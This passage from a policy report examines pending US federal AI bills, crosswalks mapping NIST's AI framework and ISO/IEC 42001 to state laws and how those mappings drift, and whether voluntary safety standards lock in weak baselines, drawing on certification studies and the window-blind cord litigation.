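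### The Senate draft and the next Congress

Senate negotiators were working on a different bargain in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that their bill would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in court. Like the House bill, the Senate bill would override state AI laws.

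A duty of care could let a court judge a developer's safeguards directly, whereas the main question under SB 53 is whether the company followed its own framework. In that respect, the Senate draft would require more of the most advanced developers than any state does. But the negotiators had published no text, and "override state AI laws" could mean Section 9's three subjects or something as broad as the 2025 moratorium. They also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, insisted that government experts take part.

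None of these bills is likely to pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the House bill after its referral to two committees the day it was introduced. If the bill hasn't passed when this Congress ends, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) argues that voters backed AI guardrails in the midterms and that her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) expects the threat of a veto to keep any law light-touch. In June, the White House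 was already sceptical of strict requirements for companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

A floor would give Trump little reason to sign, because it would leave in place the state laws he wants to remove. Democrats have less reason to accept a ceiling now than Trahan had in July, when Republicans controlled both chambers. A deal is still possible if another serious incident frightens both parties, or if Democrats accept narrow preemption in return for strict federal duties. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) argues that the midterms could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws. Meanwhile, developers have to prepare for the state laws as written, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, before the new Congress meets.

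## Crosswalks between standards and statutes, and how they drift

A developer that has to obey the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and whose customers also ask for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, can avoid some repeated work by using a crosswalk, a table that maps the requirements of one document to those of another. If a crosswalk matches a duty in SB 53 to a clause of ISO/IEC 42001, the developer may be able to show the same test report to the state and to its auditor.

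A company that builds its safety programme on a standard often relies on a crosswalk, a table linking the standard's provisions to the law's, to argue that it also obeys the law. That argument depends on the links being correct, and a change to either document can make them wrong even though the table stays the same.

### How to make a crosswalk

In NIST IR 8477, *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) set out a method for mapping cybersecurity and privacy documents. They expect the method to work for other subjects too. The mapper first writes down who will use the mapping and why, which kinds of items it will link, and how complete it will be. Including every faint resemblance makes the useful matches harder to find. The mapper then chooses a type of mapping, tries it on a sample, and has other experts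 review the sample before finishing the rest.

The simplest type of crosswalk records that two items are related, but not whether they are equivalent, one is part of the other, or they merely overlap. A set-theory mapping is more informative because it treats each requirement as a set of things to do and records which of five relationships holds between two requirements. The examples below apply this method to AI standards and laws.

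| Relationship of A to B | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | A and B have the same content | California's and Illinois's definitions of a critical safety incident |
| Subset | B contains everything in A, and more | A: set a risk tolerance (NIST's Map 1.5). B: set risk criteria, then assess and treat risks (ISO/IEC 42001, clause 6.1) |
| Superset | A contains everything in B, and more | The same pair in reverse |
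| Intersects | A and B overlap, but each has content the other lacks | A: describe the use of outside assessors (SB 53). B: involve outside assessors or uninvolved internal experts (NIST's Measure 1.3) |
| No relationship | A and B share nothing | A: report an incident to the state within 15 days (SB 53). B: run internal audits (ISO/IEC 42001, clause 9.2) |

The mapper also has to justify each relationship with one of three types of comparison. A syntactic comparison covers only the wording of the two requirements, a semantic one covers their meaning, and a functional one covers what happens when an organisation carries them out.

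The relationship between two items in a crosswalk can depend on whether the comparison is of their wording or their meaning. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and Privacy Framework each have an item on managing identities and credentials. The two items are nearly identical, but one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". Scarfone and colleagues explain that the items intersect syntactically, because each contains a word the other lacks. Semantically, they are equal if "users" and "individuals" mean the same thing in their respective documents, and one is a subset of the other if they don't.

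Two requirements can sound alike and still lead to different work. A company that wants to reuse its evidence should care most about the functional comparison, because a regulator will ask what the company did.

### Three rows of a published crosswalk

NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists mappings between its AI framework and other texts. The mapping for ISO/IEC 42001 comes from Microsoft and has no date. NIST doesn't endorse the other texts. It requires a crosswalk to reflect NIST's own framework accurately, but its listing conditions don't mention accuracy about the other text. Anyone who wants to check the ISO side has to buy the standard.

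The crosswalk hosted by NIST covers all 72 subcategories of the framework, but it is the simplest type, which matches items without describing how they are related or why they were matched. These three rows show how much information is missing.

| NIST subcategory | Matching ISO items | Functional relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 2.2: staff and partners receive training in AI risk management | Clause 7.2, competence | Intersects |
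| Measure 2.12: assess the environmental impact of training and managing models | B.5.5, societal impacts; B.4.5, computing resources | Intersects, but only if the company follows optional guidance |
| Manage 2.4: be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways | B.9.4, intended use; B.8.2, information for users; B.6.2.7, technical documentation; B.6.1.3, design processes | Intersects weakly |

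The ISO and NIST provisions on training match reasonably well. ISO's clause 7.2 requires a company to make sure that people whose work affects its AI performance are competent, through education, training or experience. A company that hired an experienced risk manager and provided no training could therefore satisfy ISO but not NIST. Clause 7.2 also covers skills, such as programming, that have little to do with risk.

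The environmental match is weaker than it appears. ISO's guidance lists environmental impact as an example of societal impact, but that guidance (the items beginning with "B") is optional. The control that B.5.5 explains requires an assessment of societal impacts without naming the environment, so a company could assess a model's effects on elections and employment, ignore its electricity use, and still pass an audit.

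The third match is the worst, and it matters most for safety. Manage 2.4 requires someone to be responsible for shutting down a misbehaving system and to have a way to do it. The four ISO items deal mainly with documents and design processes. The match has some basis, since ISO's guidance suggests telling users how and when to override a system. But a company could have an excellent user manual and complete technical documentation without a working off switch, so a compliance officer would be making a serious mistake to mark Manage 2.4 as met based on this row.

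The crosswalk also contains errors. It matches Map 1.4, on the business value of a system, to "B.2.2 Customers", but B.2.2 is about AI policy and customers are in B.10.4, so a reader can't tell whether the number or the title is wrong. It links Measure 2.1, on documenting tests, to ISO's largely unrelated guidance on communicating incidents. The whole table refers to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, not the published standard.

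Despite these faults, the crosswalk can help someone who has never opened ISO/IEC 42001 find the relevant pages much faster, but it is poor evidence of compliance.

### Why matches don't chain

If a company joins a crosswalk from a state law to NIST's framework with another from NIST's framework to ISO/IEC 42001, instead of comparing the law with the ISO standard directly, the result can be badly wrong. The law and the ISO standard may each overlap with NIST's framework but have nothing in common, just as the sets {1, 2} and {3, 4} each overlap with {2, 3} but not with each other.

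Outside assessment shows how joining links between documents can match requirements that differ. SB 53's duty to describe the use of outside assessors overlaps with Measure 1.3, which also accepts uninvolved internal experts. The published crosswalk matches Measure 1.3 to several ISO clauses, including the one on internal audits. Joining these links would match SB 53's outside assessors to ISO's internal audits. But a company's own employees can carry out an internal audit, and they would be checking its management system, not whether its model could help someone make a weapon. A developer that passed an internal audit and told California on that basis that it had used outside assessors could break SB 53's ban on misleading statements.

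Some relationships do chain, as long as the mappers compared the documents for the same reason.

| A and B | B and C | What follows for A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Any relationship | The same relationship as between B and C |
| A is a subset of B | B is a subset of C | A is a subset of C |
| A is a superset of B | B intersects C | They overlap |
| A intersects B | B is a subset of C | They overlap |
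| A is a subset of B | B intersects C | Unknown; they may share nothing |
| A intersects B | B intersects C | Unknown; they may share nothing |

An overlap between A and C is still not enough to show that a company complies with A, because what the company does under C must include everything A requires. Scarfone and colleagues caution that when mappings record how one item supports another, the link from A to B may not mean the same as the link from B to C, because each mapper had a different purpose. A simple crosswalk doesn't record which relationships hold, so a company can't safely chain its links.

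### Where drift comes from

Crosswalk drift is the growing error in a crosswalk as its two documents change. The wrong label on B.2.2 isn't drift, because it was there from the start. Drift affects links that were once correct, and it has four main sources:

- **A revised standard.** When NIST revised its Cybersecurity Framework in 2024, it reworded the items on supply-chain risk and moved them from one function to another.
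- **An amended law.** Colorado's replacement AI law has no yearly impact assessment, so a link from that duty to ISO/IEC 42001 no longer corresponds to anything the state requires.
- **A changed term.** Federal agencies now write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence".
- **A reinterpretation.** Colorado's draft rules on when software "materially influences" a decision could bring more of a company's software under the law, though the statute's wording is the same.

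Reinterpretation is the hardest of these to notice, because comparing the old and new texts of the statute would show no difference.

Errors in these mappings can last for years, as NIST's own list shows. NIST's *Crosswalk AI RMF (1.0) and ISO/IEC FDIS 23894* (2023) linked NIST's framework to the final draft of an ISO guide on AI risk. ISO published the guide soon afterwards, but the revised mapping is dated August 2025, two and a half years after the original. That revision is *Crosswalk NIST AI RMF (1.0) and ISO/IEC 23894:2023* (2025), by INCITS, a US committee for information-technology standards. INCITS's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 to NIST AI RMF (1.0)* (2025), also dated August 2025, refers to a draft of ISO's standard on impact assessments, although ISO had published the final text that May. The list also still includes a 2023 comparison with the "Proposed EU AI Act", which the EU has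 since adopted and amended.

### How fast a crosswalk could decay

A simple model illustrates how quickly a crosswalk can drift. In the model, a crosswalk links 30 of a law's 40 duties to items in a standard. Each revision of the law or the standard changes a random 10 per cent of that document's items and breaks the links to them. Each link therefore has a 0.9 chance of surviving a revision, and the expected number of valid links after n revisions is 30 × 0.9ⁿ.

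| Revisions so far | Expected valid links | Share of the 40 duties with a valid link |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 75% |
| One of the law | 27 | 68% |
| One of each | 24.3 | 61% |
| Two of the law, one of the standard | 21.9 | 55% |
| Two of each | 19.7 | 49% |

After two revisions of each document, the crosswalk still lists 30 links, but only about 20 are valid, so about one in three is wrong. If the company had joined two crosswalks through a third document that had also been revised twice, only about 16 links would still be valid, even if all 30 had originally carried through the third document.

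A wrong link can lead a company to keep paying for work that no law requires any more, or create legal risk because the company wrongly believes that its ISO procedures still cover a duty. This much drift is easy to detect. If 10 of 30 links are broken, checking five at random gives about an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. Finding one shows that the crosswalk needs work, but not which of the unchecked links are wrong.

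The 10 per cent figure is invented, and real revisions aren't random. Colorado's legislature removed the duties that most closely resembled a risk-management standard, including the risk programme and the impact assessment. A crosswalk from the original Act to NIST's framework would have lost many of its best links at once. But a legislature that changes only a law's starting date may leave every link intact.

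Renumbering can also break links where the content has barely changed. When ISO revised its information-security standard in 2022, it cut the number of controls from 114 to 93, of which only 11 were new. It merged many of the others and renumbered them all. A crosswalk that identified controls by number no longer worked, although a knowledgeable reader could have repaired most of it. The model also leaves out new duties, which nobody has linked to anything yet.

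### Has NIST revised its AI framework?

The case for tying compliance to standards depends partly on the belief that standards change less often than laws. NIST's AI framework is a difficult case for that belief, because the White House told NIST in July 2025 to revise it. Announcements of a version 2.0 have since appeared on several websites.

According to a notice above the online copy of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), version 1.0 of the AI Risk Management Framework is being updated and "a revised version is in progress". The notice was still there in August 2026, and no revised version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The revision won't necessarily be version 2.0, since NIST planned to use whole numbers for major revisions and numbers such as 1.1 for minor ones.

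Taken literally, the instruction to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change would affect only two of the framework's 72 subcategories. Govern 3.1 calls for diverse teams to inform decisions about risk, and Map 1.2 calls for demographic diversity among the people who study a system's context. No subcategory mentions misinformation or climate change, though NIST might also remove Measure 2.12, on environmental impact, if it read the instruction broadly. The heading above Govern 3.1 refers to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility". INCITS's mapping of August 2025 includes a row for that heading, although it came three weeks after the White House told NIST to delete such language.

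A developer that tests whether its models could help someone build biological weapons would lose nothing from the requested deletions. They matter more to an employer that uses the framework to justify checking its hiring software for bias. The subcategory on fairness and bias, Measure 2.11, doesn't mention diversity, so NIST might keep it, but the employer can't be sure until NIST publishes the new text.

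The framework's text has stayed the same for nearly four years, while Colorado passed an AI law, postponed it and replaced it. Sixteen months after a direct instruction from the White House, no new version had appeared. But a company that writes a crosswalk today knows that some of the framework's text is likely to change.

### ISO's slower cycle

Under ISO's general rules, its members review each standard at least every five years and vote to confirm, revise or withdraw it. No single government can order ISO to delete a paragraph. The first regular review of ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is due by the end of 2028. If members vote to revise it, drafting will probably take another two or three years, so a second edition may not appear until after 2030.

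ISO's information-security standard is a useful precedent. ISO published it in 2005 and revised it in 2013 and 2022. Certified companies had until October 2025 to move to the latest edition. A company first certified in 2014 could have followed the same edition for 11 years, far longer than most companies have been able to rely on any state AI law.

Standards can also change between regular revisions. In February 2024, ISO amended about 30 management-system standards at once, including the one on information security, to require companies to consider whether climate change is relevant to them. ISO/IEC 42001 already had the same requirement. ISO made this change the year before the White House told NIST to remove climate change from its own document. If both bodies continue this way, a crosswalk between their documents will lose links even if no legislature acts.

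Governments can also influence ISO through their national members and the experts they send. The White House's AI Action Plan calls for the United States to use its position in such bodies to promote its own approach. NIST is drafting early versions of standards on testing AI and on documenting data and models, which it plans to develop with others and submit to standards bodies. Washington can impose a policy on NIST, but it can only propose one at ISO, where the United States is one of many members.

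### The Privacy Framework's missing map

Frameworks can drift apart even without political pressure. NIST published its Privacy Framework in January 2020 and modelled it on its Cybersecurity Framework so that organisations could use the two together. In February 2024 NIST replaced the Cybersecurity Framework with version 2.0, so the two no longer matched.

In a concept paper that June, NIST (2024) acknowledged that many of the new cybersecurity items, such as a category on overseeing risk strategy, had no counterpart in the Privacy Framework. Other items still matched in content but had moved. Supply-chain risk was now under "govern" in the Cybersecurity Framework but still under "identify" in the Privacy Framework. NIST proposed leaving privacy training under "govern", although security training was under "protect", because privacy programmes cover more than data security. Matching the two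 frameworks exactly would have made the Privacy Framework worse for its main users.

NIST's *Privacy Framework 1.1* describes the planned update as "modest". NIST published a draft in April 2025 and the final version on 8 December 2026 (NIST, 2026), nearly three years after the work began. The two frameworks were misaligned for more than two and a half of those years, although the same agency wrote both and wanted them to fit together.

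NIST has also promised a mapping between version 2.0 of the Cybersecurity Framework and the new Privacy Framework. According to Data Governance Signal's *NIST finalises Privacy Framework 1.1*, NIST is still working on it and has given no date. An existing mapping from version 1.0 of the Privacy Framework to the 2025 draft of version 1.1 helps a company see what changed between versions, but not how its privacy work relates to its security work. The timing matters most in Tennessee, where the privacy law's two-year period for adopting a revision has just begun.

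The Privacy Framework weakens the claim that standards protect a company from drift, but doesn't refute it. One revision in almost seven years is infrequent compared with recent AI legislation. But a standard is rarely used alone. A company that follows three stable documents still has to deal with every change to any of them, and the official mappings may be published long after the changes.

### When "artificial intelligence" became "super intelligence"

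On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence" in their official communications. The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) explains that existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old term. The order defines SI using the existing federal definition of AI, so for now both terms cover the same systems.

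Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than people. In federal documents, a program that scores loan applications now also counts as "super intelligence". A company whose safety framework promises special precautions for "superintelligence" should define the word, or readers may not know whether the promise applies to a hypothetical future system or to everything the company sells.

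NIST adopted the new term quickly. By 30 September it had renamed its main page on AI, which first appeared in 2017. The page, NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name. In October, NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) listed super intelligence among the risks that companies manage, alongside cybersecurity and privacy. On 9 November, NIST (2026) published a draft report on attacks against "SI systems", with its number changed from AI 100-2 to SP 2400-102. A compliance team that searched for new NIST documents by the old term or number could have missed the draft.

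A change of name shouldn't invalidate a correct link, because the duties are the same. Dickey argues in *AI by any other name?* (2026) that the practical difficulty is managing two vocabularies that may refer to the same systems in some settings but not all. For example, the Texas safe harbor names a NIST document with "Artificial Intelligence" in its title. If NIST replaced that document with one about super intelligence, a court would very probably treat the replacement as the latest version, but a plaintiff could make the company argue the point.

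Definitions can cause more trouble than names. The federal statute defines AI as systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions". NIST's definition is slightly broader, covering systems that generate "outputs such as" these. A lawyer could argue that a program that only writes poems is AI under NIST's definition but not under the statute's, even though both documents used the same term before the order. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of super intelligence. If Congress adopted a definition that covered different systems, even a carefully maintained crosswalk would need a new review, starting with which products it applied to.

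### Keeping a mapping accurate

The easiest precaution is to write down exactly which texts a crosswalk links. A label such as "NIST AI RMF 1.0 to ISO/IEC 42001:2023, checked on 1 December 2026" lets readers work out when the mapping may be out of date, which they can't do with Microsoft's undated table. A crosswalk to a statute should give the date of the statute's latest amendment. If a statutory duty is vague, the mapper should also note which rule or court decision the interpretation came from, because that can change while the statute's text stays the same.

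Secure Controls Framework's *NIST IR 8477-Based Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) comes close to this ideal. It maps ISO/IEC 42001 to a private catalogue of controls, gives a relationship and a reason for each entry, and records the catalogue's version and the date, 27 March 2026. But one heading labels the standard "ISO 42001:2024" and another "ISO 42001:2023". The error is harmless because ISO published only the 2023 edition, but confusing two real editions could mislead a reader.

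Someone has to repeat the comparison whenever a document changes. This used to take an expert days, which helps explain why so many crosswalks are out of date. AI can now do much of the reading. NIST's *Using Informative References for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2026) announced a guide, published that August, to the agency's reference mappings for the Cybersecurity Framework. The guide includes examples of AI tools that help people use the mappings, on the condition that users keep evaluating and improving the tools. A person should still check the matches that the company's legal position depends on, such as the one between requirements for switching off a dangerous system.

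A company can maintain fewer crosswalks by linking each document to a single list of the company's own controls. Linking six documents directly to one another takes 15 crosswalks, and a revision to one document means rechecking five of them. Linking each document to the list takes six crosswalks, and a revision means rechecking only one. But two laws that overlap with the same control may still have no requirements in common, so the company has to check each law against its actual practices.

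The list works best if each control is tied to a hazard, meaning the harm it is supposed to prevent, and not to a clause. A developer's entry for biological weapons might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The model helps an untrained person make a biological weapon |
| Control | Test every new model for this ability before release |
| SB 53, as enacted September 2025 | Intersects: the Act also requires a published framework and a summary of results |
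| NIST AI RMF 1.0, Measure 2.6 | Subset: NIST's item covers all safety risks |
| ISO/IEC 42001:2023, control A.6.2.4 | Subset: ISO's item covers all verification and validation |
| Last checked | 1 December 2026 |

If California repealed SB 53, the developer would delete one row from its crosswalk. The hazard would remain, and anyone who proposed dropping the test would have to explain why the hazard had gone away. If the developer had filed the test under "SB 53 compliance", the repeal would have seemed like enough reason to drop it.

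Some duties don't fit this scheme. California's 15-day deadline and New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents deal with much the same hazards, but a company that recorded only the hazards could easily miss the shorter one. Deadlines, forms and notices need a separate list that changes whenever the law does. Naming a hazard also doesn't oblige a company to keep paying for the control, and managers who want to save money can still decide that the danger is small.

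## Whether voluntary standards lock in weak baselines

A company can keep its crosswalks accurate and still follow a standard that is too weak. Critics of standards-anchored compliance worry that such a standard can hold back a whole industry by setting a baseline, the level of safety practice that people treat as sufficient. The baseline is locked in if it persists because it is hard to change, even when a better one is available.

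The argument goes like this:

1. Standards committees need consensus among the firms affected, so a standard mostly requires what those firms already do.
2. The law and customers reward a firm for meeting the standard, but not for exceeding it.
3. Firms therefore stop at the standard.
4. Once many firms have invested in meeting the standard, revising it is slow.
5. So a weak baseline persists.

Suppose an expert scores ten developers from 1 to 10 on how carefully they test their models, and each gets a different score. Each developer will accept a standard up to one point above its own score, and a standard needs the support of eight of the ten to pass. The strictest standard that can pass is 4, which seven developers already meet.

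If the other three improve and nobody else changes, the average score rises from 5.5 to 6.1. If the six developers above 4 also relax to 4, the average falls to 4. A weak standard is therefore mildly useful on its own, but it does harm if it leads firms to do less than they otherwise would have or if it replaces a stricter rule.

### Who sits on the committees

ISO defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important group. This does not require unanimity, but it gives a well-organised industry a lot of influence.

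Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), a campaign group's study of the committee writing standards for the EU's AI Act, argues that technology companies are writing rules for their own products. Kroet's *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (2025) reports that 54 of the committee's 143 members represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55 per cent. Almost a quarter of those came from US companies.

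A head count doesn't show what anyone argued for, and a committee on testing AI needs people who have tested it. Outsiders also have trouble finding out what happens in the meetings. The campaign group complained to the European Commission that the standards bodies publish neither minutes nor a list of participants. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) called transparency a key principle of standard-setting and pointed to a code of conduct that participants are reminded of at the start of each meeting, but this doesn't tell the public who attended. The group took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, who wrote to the Commission's president about it in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

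Standards committees seem to agree more easily on terms and procedures than on limits. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes the ISO/IEC committee on AI as the most active and established body in the field. By then, the committee had published definitions of terms, documents on how to assess the robustness of neural networks, and guidance on managing risk. ISO/IEC 42001 is another example, since it sets no risk threshold.

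But ISO/IEC 42001 may require more than most firms already do. If it didn't, certificates would be cheap and common, but more than two years after publication only a few hundred organisations had one. Weak demand from customers could also explain that. Large firms sometimes want a demanding standard because smaller rivals will struggle to afford it. A standard written for that reason may require a lot of paperwork but not much safety.

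### Why following the industry isn't always a defence

Safe harbors support the claim that the law rewards firms for meeting a standard but not for exceeding it. Ohio's law gives a business that barely conforms to a framework the same defense as one that does twice as much.

Ordinary negligence law is stricter. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the court held tug owners liable because their tugs lacked working radios. Other tugs on the same route in March 1928 had heard the storm warnings and taken shelter. The masters of the two tugs that lost barges had brought their own radios, but the sets didn't work.

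Under Judge Learned Hand's opinion, a company can still use industry custom as evidence of care, but following custom doesn't prove that the company was careful.

The case was less radical than its reputation. The trial judge had found that radios were almost universal on coastal tugs, because so many masters bought their own. A court can more easily blame an owner for leaving out something that most crews already thought worth having. Likewise, a claimant against an AI developer would do best to point to a test that some of the developer's rivals already ran.

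A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 wouldn't protect a developer from liability if it had skipped an obvious and affordable test. This gives firms a reason to exceed a weak standard, but only where someone could prove that the missing test caused an injury. Extra testing also carries a legal risk, because a developer that finds a danger creates a document that a claimant can use against it. Environmental audits raise the same problem, and about half of US states responded by protecting companies that promptly disclosed and corrected violations their audits had found.

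Customers probably treat most certificates as pass or fail, since a certificate doesn't show how far a company exceeded the standard. Regulators can be more discerning. Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, interviewed nine environmental regulators about ISO 14001, an environmental management standard. All nine saw certification as a sign of some commitment, but one official in Wisconsin said very few regulators would give a certified facility an "auto pass".

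### Do certified firms perform better?

ISO sold management-system standards long before it worked on AI, so researchers have been able to compare firms with and without certificates. Like ISO/IEC 42001, these older standards leave each company to set its own targets.

Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 US facilities subject to clean air laws, 151 of which were certified to ISO 14001 by the end of 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 when regulators listed each facility as out of compliance. Certified facilities might have differed from the others anyway, so the researchers adjusted the comparison for how likely each facility was to become certified, which they estimated from its past violations, inspections, size, emissions and neighbourhood. Certification reduced time out of compliance by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year.

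Most of that effect comes from the adjustment. Before it, certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4 per cent of the time and the others 12.5 per cent, a gap of about one percentage point. (The paper also gives 11.4 per cent as the average for all facilities, which can't be right if the other two figures are.) The adjustment assumes that a facility's emissions affect its compliance only by changing how likely it is to join. The researchers defend this by noting that air rules mostly prescribe equipment and procedures. They got similar results without that assumption, but only by making another about the statistical distribution of factors they couldn't observe. Simpler methods also linked certification to better compliance.

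When Potoski and Prakash looked only at facilities with perfect records, they still found an effect of 6.5 points. This counts against the claim that standards help only laggards. But the study measured whether facilities obeyed the law, not whether they went beyond it, and Potoski and Prakash don't claim that ISO 14001 would work as well if the law were weaker. On this evidence, the standard helped facilities meet duties that a statute had already set.

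ISO 9001, the quality management standard, seems to help businesses without making their workers much safer. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, compared nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching adopters with similar companies that hadn't adopted the standard. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business, and the survivors' sales and employment grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but total injury costs did not.

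OHSAS 18001, a workplace health and safety standard, is a closer test, and two large studies of it have conflicting results. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with US injury data. They found that workplaces that were already safer were more likely to get certified. After matching certified workplaces with similar ones and comparing changes over time, they estimated that certification cut injuries and illnesses by a further 20 per cent.

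Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work*, followed 805 certified Danish workplaces and 12,297 others from 2010 to 2018. The certified workplaces had 14 per cent fewer severe accidents two years before certification and 15 per cent fewer three years after it, so the certificate seems to have changed almost nothing. The data can't distinguish between two explanations. The workplaces that apply may already be safe, and so need the standard much less than those that have to improve. Or workplaces may improve while they prepare for the audit, in which case the standard had its effect before the study's first measurement.

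Research on ISO 14001 is mixed too. *The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance* followed 66 Swedish firms with an environmental management system and 50 without one over 12 years, and found no statistically significant differences. With so few firms, it could easily have missed a modest effect. In data on more than 80,000 Mexican plants, those that regulators had recently fined were more likely to get certified, but regulators then fined certified plants as often as similar uncertified ones.

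Part of the explanation is symbolic adoption, in which a company gets the certificate and changes little else. Facilities that implemented ISO 14001 thoroughly had better environmental performance than uncertified ones, but certified facilities that implemented it poorly did not.

These studies suggest that management-system standards produce modest improvements in some settings and none in others. They don't show that certified firms got worse, but none of them tests whether firms that already exceeded a standard cut back once it appeared, which is what critics most need to show. The results also transfer imperfectly to frontier AI. A factory can use annual injury counts to check whether its system is working, but an AI developer can't do the same with harms as rare as a pandemic caused by its models.

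### Why an industry might stay with a worse standard

In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner (1985) asked whether an industry could get stuck with an inferior standard that every firm would rather leave, a problem they called excess inertia. Suppose two developers, A and B, both use an old safety test that auditors and customers understand, and a better test becomes available. The table lists A's payoff first.

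| | B keeps the old test | B adopts the new test |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the old test | 4, 4 | 3, 1 |
| A adopts the new test | 1, 3 | 6, 6 |

Both developers would be better off if both switched, but a developer that switches alone gets a payoff of only 1, because few customers understand its results. If they choose at the same time, A should switch only if it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to switch. Two cautious developers could therefore keep the old test indefinitely.

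They can escape if they choose one after the other and know each other's payoffs. Once A has switched, B gets 6 by following and 3 by staying. A can foresee this, so it switches first. Farrell and Saloner showed that the same reasoning works for any number of firms that all prefer the new standard and know that the others do too. The trap appears when firms are unsure of one another's preferences, because each may then be willing to switch after others do but not before.

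A standards committee lets firms talk to each other, which helps if they agree. Each developer can see from a revised standard that the others will be moving too. But Farrell and Saloner also found that communication can make inertia worse when firms' preferences differ. In a committee, a firm that dislikes the new test can object to it.

Safety standards have a more basic problem, which better coordination can't fix. Suppose the new test costs each developer an extra 4 to run. Switching together would leave each with 2, while keeping the old test leaves each with 4. Each developer now does better by keeping the old test, whatever the other does. They keep it because they prefer it, not because they are locked in. Switching would still be worthwhile overall if it saved outsiders, who have no say in the decision, more than the 4 that the two developers would lose between them.

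Widespread use doesn't necessarily make a standard hard to revise. ISO's information-security standard had tens of thousands of certified users when ISO revised it in 2022, and they had three years to move to the new version. But a standard can be revised often and still be weak, as the window-blind industry's was.

### Window-blind cords

Small children can strangle on window blind cords. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission counted at least 209 such fatal and near-fatal strangulations among children aged eight and under between 2009 and 2021, and has said in public warnings that about nine children aged five and under die this way each year.

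Manufacturers had a voluntary standard throughout those years. Under federal law, the commission may not issue a safety rule if a voluntary standard would eliminate or adequately reduce the risk and the industry is likely to comply substantially. This is stronger than a safe harbor because such a standard prevents the government from making a rule at all. Judge Pan's opinion in *Window Covering Manufacturers Association v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2023) describes what happened.

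| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1996 | The manufacturers' association adopts a standard with limits on cord length, warning labels and a ban on cords that end in a loop |
| 2018 | A revision removes hazardous cords from ready-made blinds but not from custom-made ones |
| January 2022 | The commission proposes the same requirement for custom blinds; the association presents a weaker revision |
| 15 August 2022 | The association approves its revision |
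| 28 November 2022 | The commission publishes its rule, to take effect on 30 May 2023 |
| 12 September 2023 | A federal appeals court cancels the rule |
| June 2024 | The association's revision is due to take effect |

Custom blinds made up 44 per cent of units sold and a larger share of revenue. The 2018 standard let their buyers choose a cord of up to 40 per cent of the blind's height instead of the safer wand. It also allowed continuous loops if the blind came with a device, which the buyer had to install, to hold the loop taut against the wall. The commission knew of several injuries in homes where someone had installed the device. The 2022 revision no longer allowed free-hanging cords, but it still allowed loops with these devices and retractable cords that extended up to 36 inches.

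In *Safety Standard for Operating Cords on Custom Window Coverings* (2022), the commission required custom blinds to have no cords, inaccessible cords, or cords no longer than eight inches. The association sued. The court agreed with the commission on the most important point for lock-in, that it had good evidence that the voluntary standard was inadequate. It cancelled the rule for other reasons:

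- The commission had not published the incident reports behind its estimate of the benefits.
- It had estimated the cost for custom blinds mainly from the prices of cheaper, ready-made ones.
- It gave manufacturers only 180 days to comply. One company's president had said that was enough, but 401 industry commenters had said it wasn't, and the commission's own staff had recommended one or two years.

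The duty to defer to a voluntary standard added to what the commission had to prove and could have caused longer delays, but it didn't directly defeat the rule. The association argued that the commission should have discussed the 2022 revision when it first proposed its rule. The court answered that an agency needn't evaluate an unfinished draft. If the court had decided otherwise, an industry could have delayed almost any rule by starting to revise its standard.

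The two sides disagree about what the manufacturers' standard achieved. The Window Covering Manufacturers Association's *U.S. Court of Appeals Vacates Consumer Product Safety Commission Rule* says the standard significantly reduced incidents and that members have always treated it as mandatory. The Consumer Federation of America points out that children kept dying, including a two-year-old in July 2023. The commission's rule might not have saved that child even if it had taken effect in May, since old blinds stay in homes for years. The accident data don't settle the disagreement, because in 123 of the 209 cases the commission couldn't tell whether the blind was custom or ready-made.

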